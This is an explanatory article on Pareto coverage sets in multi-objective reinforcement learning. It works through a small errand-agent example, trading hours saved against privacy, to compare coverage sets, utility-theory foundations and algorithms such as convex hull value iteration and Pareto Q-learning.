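# Pareto coverage sets in multi-objective reinforcement learning: leaving the final choice of values to people

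## Why would a learning system return several policies instead of one?

Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains systems whose behaviour has to do well by several measures at once, such as a car's speed and safety. Its methods keep a separate score for each measure, and many return a set of behaviours with different trade-offs, from which a person picks. A Pareto coverage set is the most inclusive set of this kind. It contains a best behaviour for every way of combining the scores, as long as a higher score always counts in a behaviour's favour.

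Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a single score. At each step, the learner, or agent, takes an action and the world moves to a new state, often partly by chance. The agent then receives a reward, which is a number set by the designers. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value is the expected total reward, meaning the average over all chance outcomes. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ slightly below 1 for each step of delay, so that the total stays finite even when the task never ends. Training searches for the policy with the highest value. Because values are single numbers, for any two policies either one has the higher value or they are tied, so the system needs to return only one top policy.

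Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe what changes when there are more scores. The formal model, a multi-objective Markov decision process, has the same parts as before: states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a starting distribution and a discount factor. Only the reward is different. It is now a list of two or more numbers, one for each objective, and so the value of a policy π is a list as well:

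V(π) = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … ]

Each r is the list of rewards at one step, and E is the average over random outcomes. The result is the policy's value vector.

### An errand agent with five policies

Suppose an agent books appointments, compares prices and fills in forms for its owner. Its two objectives are the hours it saves her each month and the privacy it keeps for her, scored from 0 (every shop and clinic ends up with her full file) to 10 (nobody learns anything). Five policies are available.

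| Policy | Hours saved | Privacy kept |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 7 |
| D | 0 | 10 |
| E | 2 | 4 |

We can compare some policies without deciding how much privacy is worth. B saves more hours than E and keeps more privacy, so B is better whatever the owner cares about. C is better than E for the same reason. In Pareto dominance, one value vector dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one.

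Five policies make ten pairs, and only those two have a dominant policy. In the other eight, each policy wins on one objective and loses on the other. For example, A beats E on hours but keeps no privacy, so an owner who cares a great deal about privacy would take E over A. She would take B over both, so E can still be dropped. Policies A, B, C and D are undominated. No policy in the table is at least as good as all the others on both objectives, so there is no best one to return until somebody says how to weigh hours against privacy.

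### Gaps and ties

A ranking is complete if any two alternatives are comparable, meaning that one is better or the two are equally good. Dominance gives an incomplete ranking because it cannot compare some pairs. Value completion fills those gaps, usually with weights. If an hour and a point of privacy each count one half, B scores 6.5, A, C and D score 5 each, and E scores 3, which makes all ten pairs comparable.

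Three of those answers are ties, though, and it is doubtful that anyone ever judged A and D to be equally good. A gap in a ranking is different from a tie, and philosophers have a standard test for telling them apart, which Ruth Chang named the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the usual example to Joseph Raz, who imagined a person choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, neither of which seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. But the person typically still can't decide, so the original careers were not equal.

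The same test applies to the errand agent. Suppose policy A saved six more minutes a month, making it (10.1, 0). An owner who was indifferent between A and D should now choose A, while an owner who could not compare them still could not. With equal weights, the improved A scores 5.05 and D scores 5, so those six minutes a month decide whether every shop in town gets the owner's file.

Not everyone accepts the argument's conclusion. John Broome and others think "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, so that one of the three usual relations holds between the careers but it is indeterminate which. Chang thinks the options are comparable by a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. Others suspect that we just don't know enough to rank them. On all of these accounts, the designers lack a ranking of A and D when training starts, so the dispute matters less for the design of a learning system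 than it might seem. If the problem is ignorance, they also have a good reason to wait before ranking them, since the owner may learn something from seeing what the policies do.

The gaps also appear in data. Preference-based reinforcement learning, a method behind many language models, infers a reward from people's comparisons of two pieces of behaviour instead of using a hand-written one. Its standard model assumes that people can always answer. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, point out that practitioners commonly discard the comparisons that people decline to make. They propose four permitted answers: the first is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or they are incomparable. An "incomparable" answer may come from a muddled question or a careless judge, but it may also show where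 objectives conflict. Drago and colleagues also prove that, with two or more objectives, no model of the judge that meets their basic requirements gives a convex fitting problem, so there is no guarantee that an optimiser will avoid getting stuck in a false minimum.

### Many utility functions in place of one

Economists met the same difficulty decades earlier. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose preferences over gambles obey a few axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns each outcome a single number. One of the axioms is completeness, which requires that for any two gambles the person either prefers one or is indifferent. They had doubts about this axiom and remarked that without it one would get "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", which they left for later work.

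Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, looked for a single utility function that preserves every preference a person does have, meaning that whenever she prefers gamble p to gamble q, p has the higher expected utility. (One of his theorems was false as stated, but Aumann (1964), in a correction, showed that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the ordering, as they do for Pareto dominance between value vectors.) However, p can also have the higher expected utility when she has not ranked the two. The half-and-half weights preserve both of the errand agent's dominance rankings, but the resulting scores don't show that A and D were unranked.

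Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, kept the gaps by using a set of utility functions, U, in place of one:

p ≽ q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

p is at least as good as q exactly when every function in the set gives p an expected value at least as high as q's. If some functions give p the higher value and others give q the higher value, the pair has no ranking. Dubra and colleagues proved that such a set exists whenever preferences over gambles satisfy two of the standard axioms, independence and continuity, and the possible prizes form a compact metric space (a technical condition that any finite list of prizes meets). Independence requires that mixing both gambles with the same third gamble does not change their order. Continuity rules out sudden reversals in the limit.

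A policy is a gamble in this sense because its results in any given month depend on chance. Pareto dominance is the case where U, the set of utility functions, contains one function that counts only hours and another that counts only privacy. An owner who knows a little more about her values has a different set and fewer pairs of policies she cannot rank. If she can say only that hours should carry between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight, we can compare two policies by checking only the two ends of that range, because the scores in between lie on a straight line.

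| Policy | Score with hours at 0.4 | Score with hours at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| C | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| D | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| E | 3.2 | 2.8 |

B now beats every other policy at both ends, and E loses to every other policy. A, C and D remain unranked among themselves, but the owner can choose B without ranking them or doing most of the weighing.

This also explains exactly why a system might return several policies. Manolo (2002), a paper also titled *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* and apparently a draft of the published one under a pen name, compares the two approaches as methods of choice. Maximising a single function of Aumann's kind leads to an option that nothing else beats, while maximising over the whole set U leads to all such options. For the errand agent, the half-and-half weights return B, and the pair of functions for hours and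 privacy returns A, B, C and D. Choosing any of the four is rational on the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls maximization, which holds that a choice is justified when no alternative is better. The stricter view, optimization, requires an option at least as good as all the others, and dominance alone doesn't give the errand agent one.

### The case against fixing the weights first

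Most practitioners instead write one reward that adds up everything they care about, train a policy, then adjust the numbers and retrain until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object to this routine for several reasons, most plainly that designers see only the policies their guesses happen to produce and stop at the first tolerable one. The guide's evidence comes from the control of a wet clutch, which should engage fast and smoothly. In 2012, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues trained a controller on a single reward, with acceptable results. A year later, Brys and colleagues tried several utility functions on the same task and found better policies. This one case hardly proves that hand-tuned rewards usually go wrong, but it shows that designers can settle for an acceptable policy when better ones are available.

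Weights also give poor control over results. An engineer who wants twice the power output from a plant can't just double the weight on power, because the link between weights and results may well be non-linear. The errand agent has the same problem. B is the best policy when the weight on hours is 0.4, and it is still the best at 0.7. A ties with B at five sevenths, or about 0.71, and is the best policy at any higher weight. A small increase in the weight around that point therefore lowers the owner's privacy from 5 to 0.

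Whoever chooses the weights that combine several objectives into a single score is deciding for other people. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a reservoir, where farmers downstream want water and residents on the shore fear floods. They argue that the government should choose the weights, but that the choice falls to engineers, who have to guess both what the public wants and how the weights will affect the system's behaviour. A single score also makes decisions hard to explain afterwards. If a household robot breaks a vase, its designers might learn only that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451. With separate scores, they might learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5 per cent. They could then discuss whether that estimate or the robot's priorities were wrong.

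Some preferences can't be expressed as a reward at each step. Suppose the owner's utility for a month is the lower of her totals on the two objectives. If one errand earns (4, 0) and the next earns (0, 4), the totals are (4, 4) and her utility is 4. But an agent that receives the lower number at each step gets 0 both times. Standard learning methods rely on rewards that add up over time, and this utility function doesn't. People also change their minds. An agent with one built-in weighting then needs retraining, while an owner with four stored policies only has to switch to another.

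None of this makes a set necessary every time. Hayes and colleagues distinguish six scenarios, and two of them end with a single policy.

| Scenario | What happens to the preferences | Example | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown utility function | They become explicit only after training | Wind farm with poorly understood wear on its turbines | Several |
| Decision support | They stay implicit, and people pick from the set | Local council choosing how to run a reservoir | Several |
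| Known utility function | They are clear before training | Wind farm operator with settled priorities | One |
| Interactive decision support | The user reveals them during training | Traveller ranking sample journeys | One |
| Dynamic utility function | They change over time | Military purchasing under successive governments | Several |
| Review and adjust | The user checks the choice before it takes effect, and may revise it | Traveller who reconsiders comfort and cost | Several |

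The review can lead people to change the objectives themselves. In the guide's traffic example, a city treats pollution as one objective, sees from a map that the air around a school is bad, and splits the objective in two.

### Is one number enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) take the opposite view in *Reward is enough*. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, by which they mean a single number. They accept that people have many goals, but hold that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of them. They treat multi-objective learning as a solution for special cases, less likely to generalise than a solution to the general problem.

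In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reverse the last point. A single reward is a list of length one, so methods for lists also cover single rewards, but not the other way round. This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't show that intelligence needs the extra generality, and they grant that an agent could acquire knowledge, or learn by imitation, from a scalar reward. Their evidence from biology has a similar limit. Animals do seem to have several drives that work at different speeds (pain needs a response now, hunger can wait for hours), but evolution built animals that way, and an engineered agent might work differently.

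Their argument from changing goals is stronger. An agent that receives only a single reward blending hours and privacy has no separate record of either to use when the owner's priorities change. If it receives them as separate rewards, it can learn about policies the owner doesn't want yet.

They also argue that some preferences can't be written as a scalar function, such as a lexicographic ordering that always puts privacy first and uses hours only to break ties. This is true where scores vary continuously, but not with five policies, since a weight of 0.99 on privacy ranks them in exactly the lexicographic order, D, C, B, E, A.

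Weighted sums, which Silver and colleagues rely on, have a further weakness. Vamplew and colleagues note that some undominated trade-offs lie where the Pareto front curves inward, and that no weighting selects them. In the small example, C is one of these. It outscores B only if hours carry less than two sevenths of the weight, and it outscores D only if they carry more than half. An owner who wants at least 6 points of privacy, and as many hours as she can get after that, should choose C, but no weighting will return it.

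## Which policies must the set contain?

Whether policy C belongs in the set depends on what we assume about the owner. If she is sure to choose by a weighted sum, the system can discard C. Otherwise it may have to keep C. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues work out which policies the set needs from the utility functions a user might have and the kinds of policy she would accept. They call this the utility-based approach and contrast it with the common habit of taking the Pareto front as the answer to every problem.

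### A best policy for every utility function

Write Π for all the policies open to the agent and V(π) for the value vector of policy π. For a given class of utility functions, the undominated set contains every policy that is best for at least one of them:

U(Π) = { π in Π : some u in the class has u(V(π)) ≥ u(V(π′)) for every π′ in Π }

This is enough for any owner in the class, and often more than enough. Suppose the errand agent had a further policy, B2, that used different shops from B but earned the same (8, 5). The undominated set would contain both, though no owner needs more than one of them. A coverage set can leave out the surplus:

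CS ⊆ U(Π), and for every u in the class, some π in CS has u(V(π)) ≥ u(V(π′)) for every π′ in Π

A problem has only one undominated set but may have several coverage sets, here one with B and another with B2. The policies a set must contain also depend on where the agent starts, because a value vector averages over the possible starting situations. A set that works for one mix of starts may lack a policy needed for another.

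Suppose first that the owner uses a weighted sum, written w·V(π), where w is the list of weights. The undominated set for weighted sums is the convex hull, and a coverage set for them is a convex coverage set:

CH(Π) = { π in Π : some w has w·V(π) ≥ w·V(π′) for every π′ in Π }

CCS ⊆ CH(Π), and for every w, some π in CCS has w·V(π) ≥ w·V(π′) for every π′ in Π

For the errand agent, D has the highest weighted sum when the weight on hours is below 5/13 (about 0.38), B has the highest between 5/13 and 5/7, and A has the highest above 5/7. C never has the highest, so the convex coverage set is A, B and D. The name "undominated set" can be misleading, because no policy Pareto-dominates C and yet C is not in the undominated set for weighted sums. A policy worth (9, 2.5), halfway between A and B, would tie with both at a weight of exactly 5/7 on hours and score lower than one of them at every other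 weight. It would therefore belong to the convex hull, but a convex coverage set could omit it.

A weighted sum is sometimes exactly the right utility function. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mining company that sells its minerals at prices that change daily. The prices are the weights, and the weighted sum is the company's income. But the owner might prefer a poorer site with a little of each mineral, because it keeps two clients partly satisfied. Like the choice of C, her choice may not be optimal under any set of weights. In that case her utility function is nonlinear, whether or not she could write it down.

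The wider class contains every strictly increasing utility function, meaning any rule by which a gain on one objective with no loss on the others always counts as an improvement. The corresponding sets come from Pareto dominance, which we can write as ≻:

PF(Π) = { V(π) : π in Π, and no π′ in Π has V(π′) ≻ V(π) }

PCS: a set of undominated policies such that, for every π′ in Π, some π in the set has V(π) ≻ V(π′) or V(π) = V(π′)

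PF(Π) is the Pareto front and PCS is a Pareto coverage set. For the errand agent it is A, B, C and D.

Even in a bigger problem, every undominated policy is the best choice under some strictly increasing utility function. Patrice Perny and Paul Weng showed this in 2010, as Roijers and colleagues report, with a function named after the mathematician Chebyshev. It measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point on each objective, weights the shortfalls, and scores the policy by the largest. (A tiny extra penalty on the sum of the shortfalls makes the function strictly increasing.) Suppose the ideal is (10, 10), with weights of 0.3 on hours and 0.7 on privacy. C falls short by 7 hours and 3 points of privacy, or 2.1 each after weighting. The largest weighted shortfall is 3.0 for D, 3.5 for B, 4.2 for E and 7.0 for A, so C is the best choice. With the right weights, the same function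 picks out any point on the front. So if all we know is that the owner's utility function is increasing, we can't drop any of those points.

If we know more about people's preferences, we can drop some policies from the set. In 2013, Perny and colleagues proposed a fairness assumption that when the total over all objectives stays the same, a more even split is better. To apply it, we sort each policy's values from lowest to highest, take running totals, and compare those by Pareto dominance. B becomes (5, 13), C becomes (3, 10), A and D both become (0, 10), and E becomes (2, 6), so only B remains. But this treats an hour as worth the same as a point of privacy, which nobody has established. The assumption is more natural where each objective is a different person's welfare, and Hayes and colleagues recommend it for an agent that has to be fair to several people.

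### Coin flips and schedules

So far the agent has had to choose one of five policies and follow it every month. If it may also act at random or base its actions on a record of past months, the list of policies changes.

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation, whereas a stochastic policy may choose at random. A stationary policy looks only at the current state, whereas a non-stationary one may also consult the time or what has happened so far. With a single reward that adds up over time, none of this matters, because some deterministic stationary policy is always among the best. Weighted sums inherit this result, since we can apply the weights to each step's rewards instead of to the totals:

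w·E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + … ] = E[ w·r₁ + γ w·r₂ + … ]

For any fixed weights, the problem has a single reward, so neither randomization nor memory can improve on the best deterministic stationary policy. A convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies therefore still contains an optimal policy for every weighted sum of the objectives, even when randomized and history-dependent policies are allowed.

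Other increasing functions don't work this way. D. J. White showed in 1982 that memory alone can produce better policies, and Roijers and colleagues adapt his example. There is one state and there are three actions, which earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). An agent without memory or coins has to repeat one action for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three possibilities are worth (30, 0), (0, 30) and (10, 10), and none dominates another. An agent that can remember its last move may alternate between the first two actions, which is worth

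( 3/(1 − γ²), 3γ/(1 − γ²) ) ≈ (15.8, 14.2)

This dominates (10, 10), as it does for any discount factor above 0.5. The rewards for the second objective each arrive a step late, and with a discount factor below 0.5 their discounted total is less than the third action earns for that objective.

Allowing memory also adds undominated policies. Every schedule that uses only the first two actions has values that add up to 30, so no such schedule can dominate another. There are infinitely many ways to split the 30, and the Pareto front grows from three points to infinitely many in a problem with one state.

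The errand agent can do the same. If it follows B and D in alternate months, the owner averages (4, 7.5) a month, which beats C's (3, 7) on both objectives. The Pareto coverage set of A, B, C and D is therefore correct only if the agent has to stay with one policy.

A coin flip between B and D each month has the same average. Peter Vamplew, Richard Dazeley and colleagues showed in 2009 that such mixtures make the Pareto coverage set unnecessary. A mixture policy draws one policy from a list, with fixed probabilities, at the start of each run, and follows it to the end. If it draws B with probability p and D otherwise, its value vector is

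p·(8, 5) + (1 − p)·(0, 10) = (8p, 10 − 5p)

As p goes from 0 to 1, this traces the straight line from D to B. Another line runs from B to A. For any policy below these lines, such as C, some mixture dominates it. No policy can lie above them, because some weighted sum would then rank it higher than A, B and D, and for every weighting one of those three is best. So if the owner accepts coin flips, the system can store just A, B and D and mix them to get the other policies it needs. It has to mix neighbours, because an even mix of A and D averages (5, 5), which is worse than B.

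Roijers and colleagues sort these results into six cases. Hayes and colleagues keep those cases and sort their longer list of scenarios into them.

| Possible utility functions | Random choice | If one policy is enough | If the system needs several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | Makes no difference | One deterministic stationary policy | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies |
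| Any increasing function | Not acceptable | One deterministic policy, possibly non-stationary | Pareto coverage set of deterministic policies, including non-stationary ones |
| Any increasing function | Acceptable | One mixture of deterministic stationary policies | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies, to be mixed |

A Pareto coverage set is required in only one of the six cases, when the utility function is unknown and may be nonlinear, and policies cannot choose actions at random. Roijers and colleagues call this surprising, since the Pareto front is the most common answer in the field. Which set is required also affects the amount of computation, because a convex coverage set is usually much smaller than a Pareto coverage set.

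Random choice is sometimes unacceptable. The survey gives the example of a patient, who may reasonably object to a doctor flipping a coin between treatments. Hayes and colleagues add the example of a reservoir, whose operators should reject any policy with some chance of opening the gates and draining all the water onto the town below, however good its other outcomes. I doubt that randomness is the real problem with the reservoir policy, because a deterministic policy that drains the reservoir only after an unusual storm could carry exactly the same risk. Both policies are bad because a good average can include a disaster, and the value vector shows only the average.

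### The average result, or the result each time

Everything above applies the utility function to a policy's average results. We could instead apply it to each result and then take the average. The field has rather similar names for the two:

Scalarised expected returns: u( E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + … ] )

Expected scalarised returns: E[ u( r₁ + γ r₂ + … ) ]

We can call the two quantities the utility of the average and the average utility. They are equal when the utility function is a weighted sum, but they can differ greatly for other functions, as in the example of the errand agent. Suppose the owner needs at least 3 hours and at least 7 points of privacy in the same month. Her utility is 1 if she gets both and 0 otherwise, plus 0.01 times the sum of the two values, so that a little more of either is always slightly better. Suppose also that each policy earns exactly its listed values every month.

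| | What happens in a month | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | (3, 7) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Coin flip between B and D | (8, 5) or (0, 10) | 1.115 | 0.115 |

Flipping a fair coin between B and D each month averages (4, 7.5), which clears both thresholds, so the utility of the average is 1.115. But no single month clears both. In a B month she has too little privacy (utility 0.13), and in a D month she saves no time (0.10). A coin that favours B by 60 to 40 has a slightly higher utility of the average, 1.118, but every month still misses one of the thresholds.

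The right calculation depends on whether the owner cares about the average result or each individual result. Hayes's doctoral thesis, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns* (2022), gives the example of a power station that burns fossil fuel. If the law limits its emissions over a year, clean days can offset dirty ones, so the average matters. If the law sets a daily limit, every day must meet it. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) describes two commuters. One wants to keep to a monthly travel budget and be on time at least 75 per cent of the time, and the other can't be late on any day. The paper uses the utility of the average for the first commuter and the average utility for the second. The utility of the average is clearly right for the budget, but it works for punctuality only if the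 system scores each late arrival as an objective, because an average journey time of 28 minutes doesn't show how many journeys took 40.

The length of a run matters as well. Suppose the errand agent's owner cares about her monthly average over a year, and the agent flips its coin every month to choose between B and D. She meets both thresholds if B comes up five, six or seven times out of twelve, which happens in about 61 per cent of years. If the agent alternates B and D instead, the average over many years is the same, but she gets (4, 7.5) and meets both thresholds every year. If she needs to meet both thresholds every month, neither method works and she should take C.

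Memory is more valuable when policies are judged by their average utility over runs. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, the utility of a run is the lower of its two totals. The agent has collected either (3, 3) or (5, 0), with equal probability, when it reaches a state where it can earn either (4, 4) or (0, 5). After (3, 3) it should take (4, 4), for a utility of 7, and after (5, 0) it should take (0, 5), for a utility of 5. These average 6. An agent that ignores its history does best by always taking (4, 4), which gives 7 or 4 and averages 5.5, and choosing at random between the two options lowers that average.

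The taxonomy is limited because Roijers and colleagues define a policy's utility as a function of its average value vector. If utility is instead calculated for each run and then averaged, mixing policies no longer makes a smaller set sufficient. An owner with thresholds needs C itself, because choosing at random among A, B and D cannot replace it.

### Keeping the whole range of results

In 2021 Hayes and colleagues noted that nobody had yet defined a coverage set for the average utility. A year later, Hayes's thesis proposed one. It observes that average value vectors are not enough to define such a set, and illustrates this with two lotteries. The first pays (8, 2) with probability 0.6 and (6, 1) otherwise, and the second pays (5, 1) with probability 0.9 and (8, 0) otherwise. The first has the better average on both objectives, (7.2, 1.6) against (5.3, 0.9). But the average utility depends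 on the utilities of the individual outcomes, such as u(8, 2) and u(6, 1), which we can't recover from the averages.

A Pareto front computed from average returns can leave out the policy a person would prefer. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. A patient wants a treatment that balances effectiveness and comfort, and her utility is the product of the two. Treatment 1 has equal chances of being fully effective but miserable, (1, 0), or comfortable but useless, (0, 1). Treatment 2 gives (0.45, 0.45) for certain. Treatment 1 averages (0.5, 0.5), so it Pareto-dominates treatment 2. But its average utility is 0, because one objective is always 0, while treatment 2 has a utility of 0.2025. A system that returned only the Pareto front would discard the treatment that is better for her.

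Both works therefore compare whole distributions of results, using an idea from economics. With one objective, X is at least as good as Y for everyone with an increasing utility function if X is never more likely than Y to end up at or below any given level. This is first-order stochastic dominance. For several objectives, let F(v) be the probability that a result is no higher than v on every objective at once. Hayes defines dominance as follows:

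X dominates Y if F_X(v) ≤ F_Y(v) for every v, and F_X(v) < F_Y(v) for at least one v

The policies that no other policy dominates in this sense form what Hayes calls the ESR (expected scalarised returns) set. On this test, the errand owner keeps C even if the agent may flip coins. A coin flip between B and D does not dominate C, because it has an even chance of choosing D, which gives (1, 10), while C has no chance of a result no higher than (1, 10).

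Röpke and colleagues strengthen the condition. One distribution distributionally dominates another if it meets the F condition and is also strictly better, by first-order stochastic dominance, on at least one objective taken alone. Writing Z(π) for the distribution of results under π and ≻_d for this relation, they define two sets:

Distributional undominated set: { π : no π′ has Z(π′) ≻_d Z(π) }

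Convex distributional undominated set: { π : no mixture λ₁Z(π₁) + λ₂Z(π₂) + … ≻_d Z(π) }

The larger set contains the whole Pareto front, so it also serves an owner who cares about averages. The convex version removes policies that are dominated by a mixture of others, and is meant for owners who care only about average utility. It always contains the convex hull, but it may lack some policies on the Pareto front and include others that are off it. In every experiment Röpke and colleagues ran, it contained the whole front.

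Both sets come with a guarantee, and the guarantee has a condition that is easy to miss. It covers people who are risk-averse across objectives, which with two objectives x₁ and x₂ means that

∂²u / ∂x₁∂x₂ ≤ 0

In words, a gain on one objective is worth no more when you already have a lot of the other. Someone like this would rather have one good thing for certain than a gamble between both and neither. The patient in the example has a product utility, whose cross-derivative is 1, so the theorems don't cover her, even though treatment 2 happens to survive the test in her case. They don't cover the errand owner with two thresholds either, since 7 points of privacy are worth a great deal to her if she has her 3 hours and almost nothing if she doesn't.

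The owner can lose when the set drops distributionally dominated policies. Suppose the agent has only two policies to offer. Each month, the first gives (10, 10) or (0, 0) with equal chances, and the second gives (10.1, 0) or (0, 10) with equal chances. The second distributionally dominates the first because it is never more likely to end up at or below any given pair of values, and it does slightly better on hours alone. The distributional undominated set therefore drops the first policy, even though that policy satisfies the owner in half of all months, for an average utility of 0.60, while the second never satisfies her and has an average utility of about 0.10. Hayes's test also drops the first policy. The thesis states its definitions for every increasing utility function, but the theorem behind them for two objectives assumes the same condition on the cross-derivative.

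So neither proposal covers every increasing utility function when the goal is to maximise average utility, as a Pareto coverage set does when the goal is to maximise the utility of the average. They do cover a large and plausible class of people, and they keep information that an average loses. As Hayes points out, a user who sees the distributions can avoid a policy with an unacceptable chance of a bad outcome. But the user has to choose from a longer list. On random test problems with 15 states, the distributional undominated set of Röpke and colleagues contained 639 policies on average, and only about 3 per cent of them were on the Pareto front.

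## How is the set computed when the problem is small?

We found the errand agent's coverage set by comparing five rows of a table. Most problems don't come with such a table, and writing one out is impractical even for small tasks. A task with 8 states and 7 actions has 7⁸, or about 5.8 million, deterministic stationary policies. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids listing them by working out the best decision state by state, and methods for several objectives build on it in two ways. Inner-loop methods change the solver so that it handles sets of value vectors instead of single numbers. Outer-loop methods run an unmodified solver repeatedly, each time on a different single-objective problem.

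To follow either kind, we need to split the errand agent's month into decisions, and we'll suppose there are two. The agent first either opens accounts with the shops and clinics or does everything as a guest, and its options for the rest of the month depend on that choice. The rewards, with hours first and privacy second, add up to the values of the same five policies as before.

| First decision | Reward | Rest of the month | Reward | Total |
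|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open accounts | (2, 0) | Share the full file | (8, 0) | A (10, 0) |
| Open accounts | (2, 0) | Share only what each shop needs | (6, 5) | B (8, 5) |
| Open accounts | (2, 0) | Use the accounts for appointments only | (1, 7) | C (3, 7) |
| Stay a guest | (0, 4) | Give no personal details | (0, 6) | D (0, 10) |
| Stay a guest | (0, 4) | Fill in every form in full | (2, 0) | E (2, 4) |

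### Sets of vectors in place of numbers

With one reward, the classic method is value iteration, which Richard Bellman described in 1957. It gives each pair of a state s and an action a a number Q(s, a), the most the agent can expect to earn from then on if it takes that action. It then repeats one update until the numbers settle:

Q(s, a) ← E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The values of earlier decisions therefore reflect good decisions later in the task.

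Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, keep a set of vectors for each pair of state and action, and replace the maximum with a hull operation:

Q(s, a) ← E[ r + γ hull( all vectors in Q(s′, a′), for every a′ ) ]

The hull operation in convex hull value iteration keeps each vector that has the highest weighted sum for at least one weight vector and deletes the rest.

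For the errand agent, we start at the end of the month. If the agent has accounts, it can still earn (8, 0), (6, 5) or (1, 7). The best of these is (1, 7) when the weight on hours is below 2/7, (8, 0) when it is above 5/7, and (6, 5) in between, so we keep all three. If the agent is a guest, (2, 0) is best when the weight on hours is above 3/4 and (0, 6) is best below that, so we keep both. Adding the first decision's reward to each vector gives (10, 0), (8, 5) and (3, 7) for opening accounts, and (0, 10) and (2, 4) for staying a guest. A last hull operation over all five vectors deletes C and E, which the pruning within each branch had kept, and leaves A, B and D, the convex coverage set from the previous section.

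Random transitions make the sets larger. When an action can lead to more than one state, the agent can plan a different continuation for each, so the update has to average every combination. Suppose a third opening move left the agent either with accounts or as a guest, with equal probability and no immediate reward. Three continuations in one state and two in the other give six averages, of which four are undominated: (5, 0), (4, 3), (3, 5.5) and (0.5, 6.5).

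The method can be proved correct by fixing any weight vector w and following only the vector with the highest weighted sum in each set. The agent can pick its continuation separately for each next state, so the highest weighted sum among the averaged vectors equals the average of the next states' highest weighted sums. The hull operation never deletes all the vectors that are best for w. For these best vectors, the update is therefore ordinary value iteration with the single reward w·r, and one run gives the results of separate runs for every possible w.

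Barrett and Narayanan's first example is a guinea pig in a maze with four stashes of hay and carrot, worth (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). As with C, no weighting selects the last stash. Their larger test is a small grid in which an agent fetches two resources and has a 10 per cent chance of being attacked each time it enters an enemy square. The three objectives are the two resources and avoiding attacks. The method found six policies, which range from fetching one resource safely to crossing both enemy squares to fetch both resources.

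If we know something about the weights, the hull operation can delete more vectors. Earlier we supposed the owner was sure only that hours should carry between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight. With that restriction, only (6, 5) is left in the state with accounts, only (0, 6) is left for a guest, and only policy B is left at the start. The method then does hardly more work than ordinary value iteration.

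The method requires the transition probabilities and rewards in advance, because its update averages over next states. It also returns only policies that are optimal for some weighted sum of the objectives.

### Learning the Pareto front from experience

D. J. White, whose three-action example appeared in the previous section, had already proposed a similar procedure in 1982 for a wider class of owners. After each step, it deletes only Pareto-dominated vectors. For the errand agent, it deletes E at the start and keeps C. But Pareto pruning also keeps the schedules that depend on memory, and there can be a great many of them. In White's one-state problem, the two actions worth (3, 0) and (0, 3) give 2ᵏ undominated vectors after k steps, which is over a million after twenty.

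Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, start from White's procedure and drop the need for a known model. Their method, Pareto Q-learning, extends Q-learning, in which an agent improves its estimates by trial and error:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Each time the agent takes action a in state s, the estimate moves a fraction α of the way towards what the agent has just observed.

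It isn't obvious how to do this with sets, because to move an old vector towards a new one, we have to know which new vector it corresponds to. We could give each pair a common label, but the sets change during training. Suppose the errand agent has opened accounts many times and always shared the full file afterwards. When it first tries sharing less, the later state gains a vector with no partner in the earlier state. Other vectors lose their partners when better estimates show that those partners are dominated, and training for the vectors left behind has to start again.

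Pareto Q-learning avoids the matching by storing two things separately for each pair of state and action. One is R(s, a), the average immediate reward so far. The other is ND(s, a), the current list of undominated vectors in the next state. The program adds them only when it needs the full set:

Q_set(s, a) = R(s, a) ⊕ γ ND(s, a)

The sign ⊕ means adding the reward to each vector in the list. Opening accounts, for example, has an average reward of (2, 0) and the list (8, 0), (6, 5), (1, 7). The average reward and the list can each change without affecting the other.

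If an action can lead to several states, the program keeps a reward and a list for each state, counts how often each one occurs, and uses the frequencies as probabilities. The method needs no model to start, but in random environments it learns a small one as it runs.

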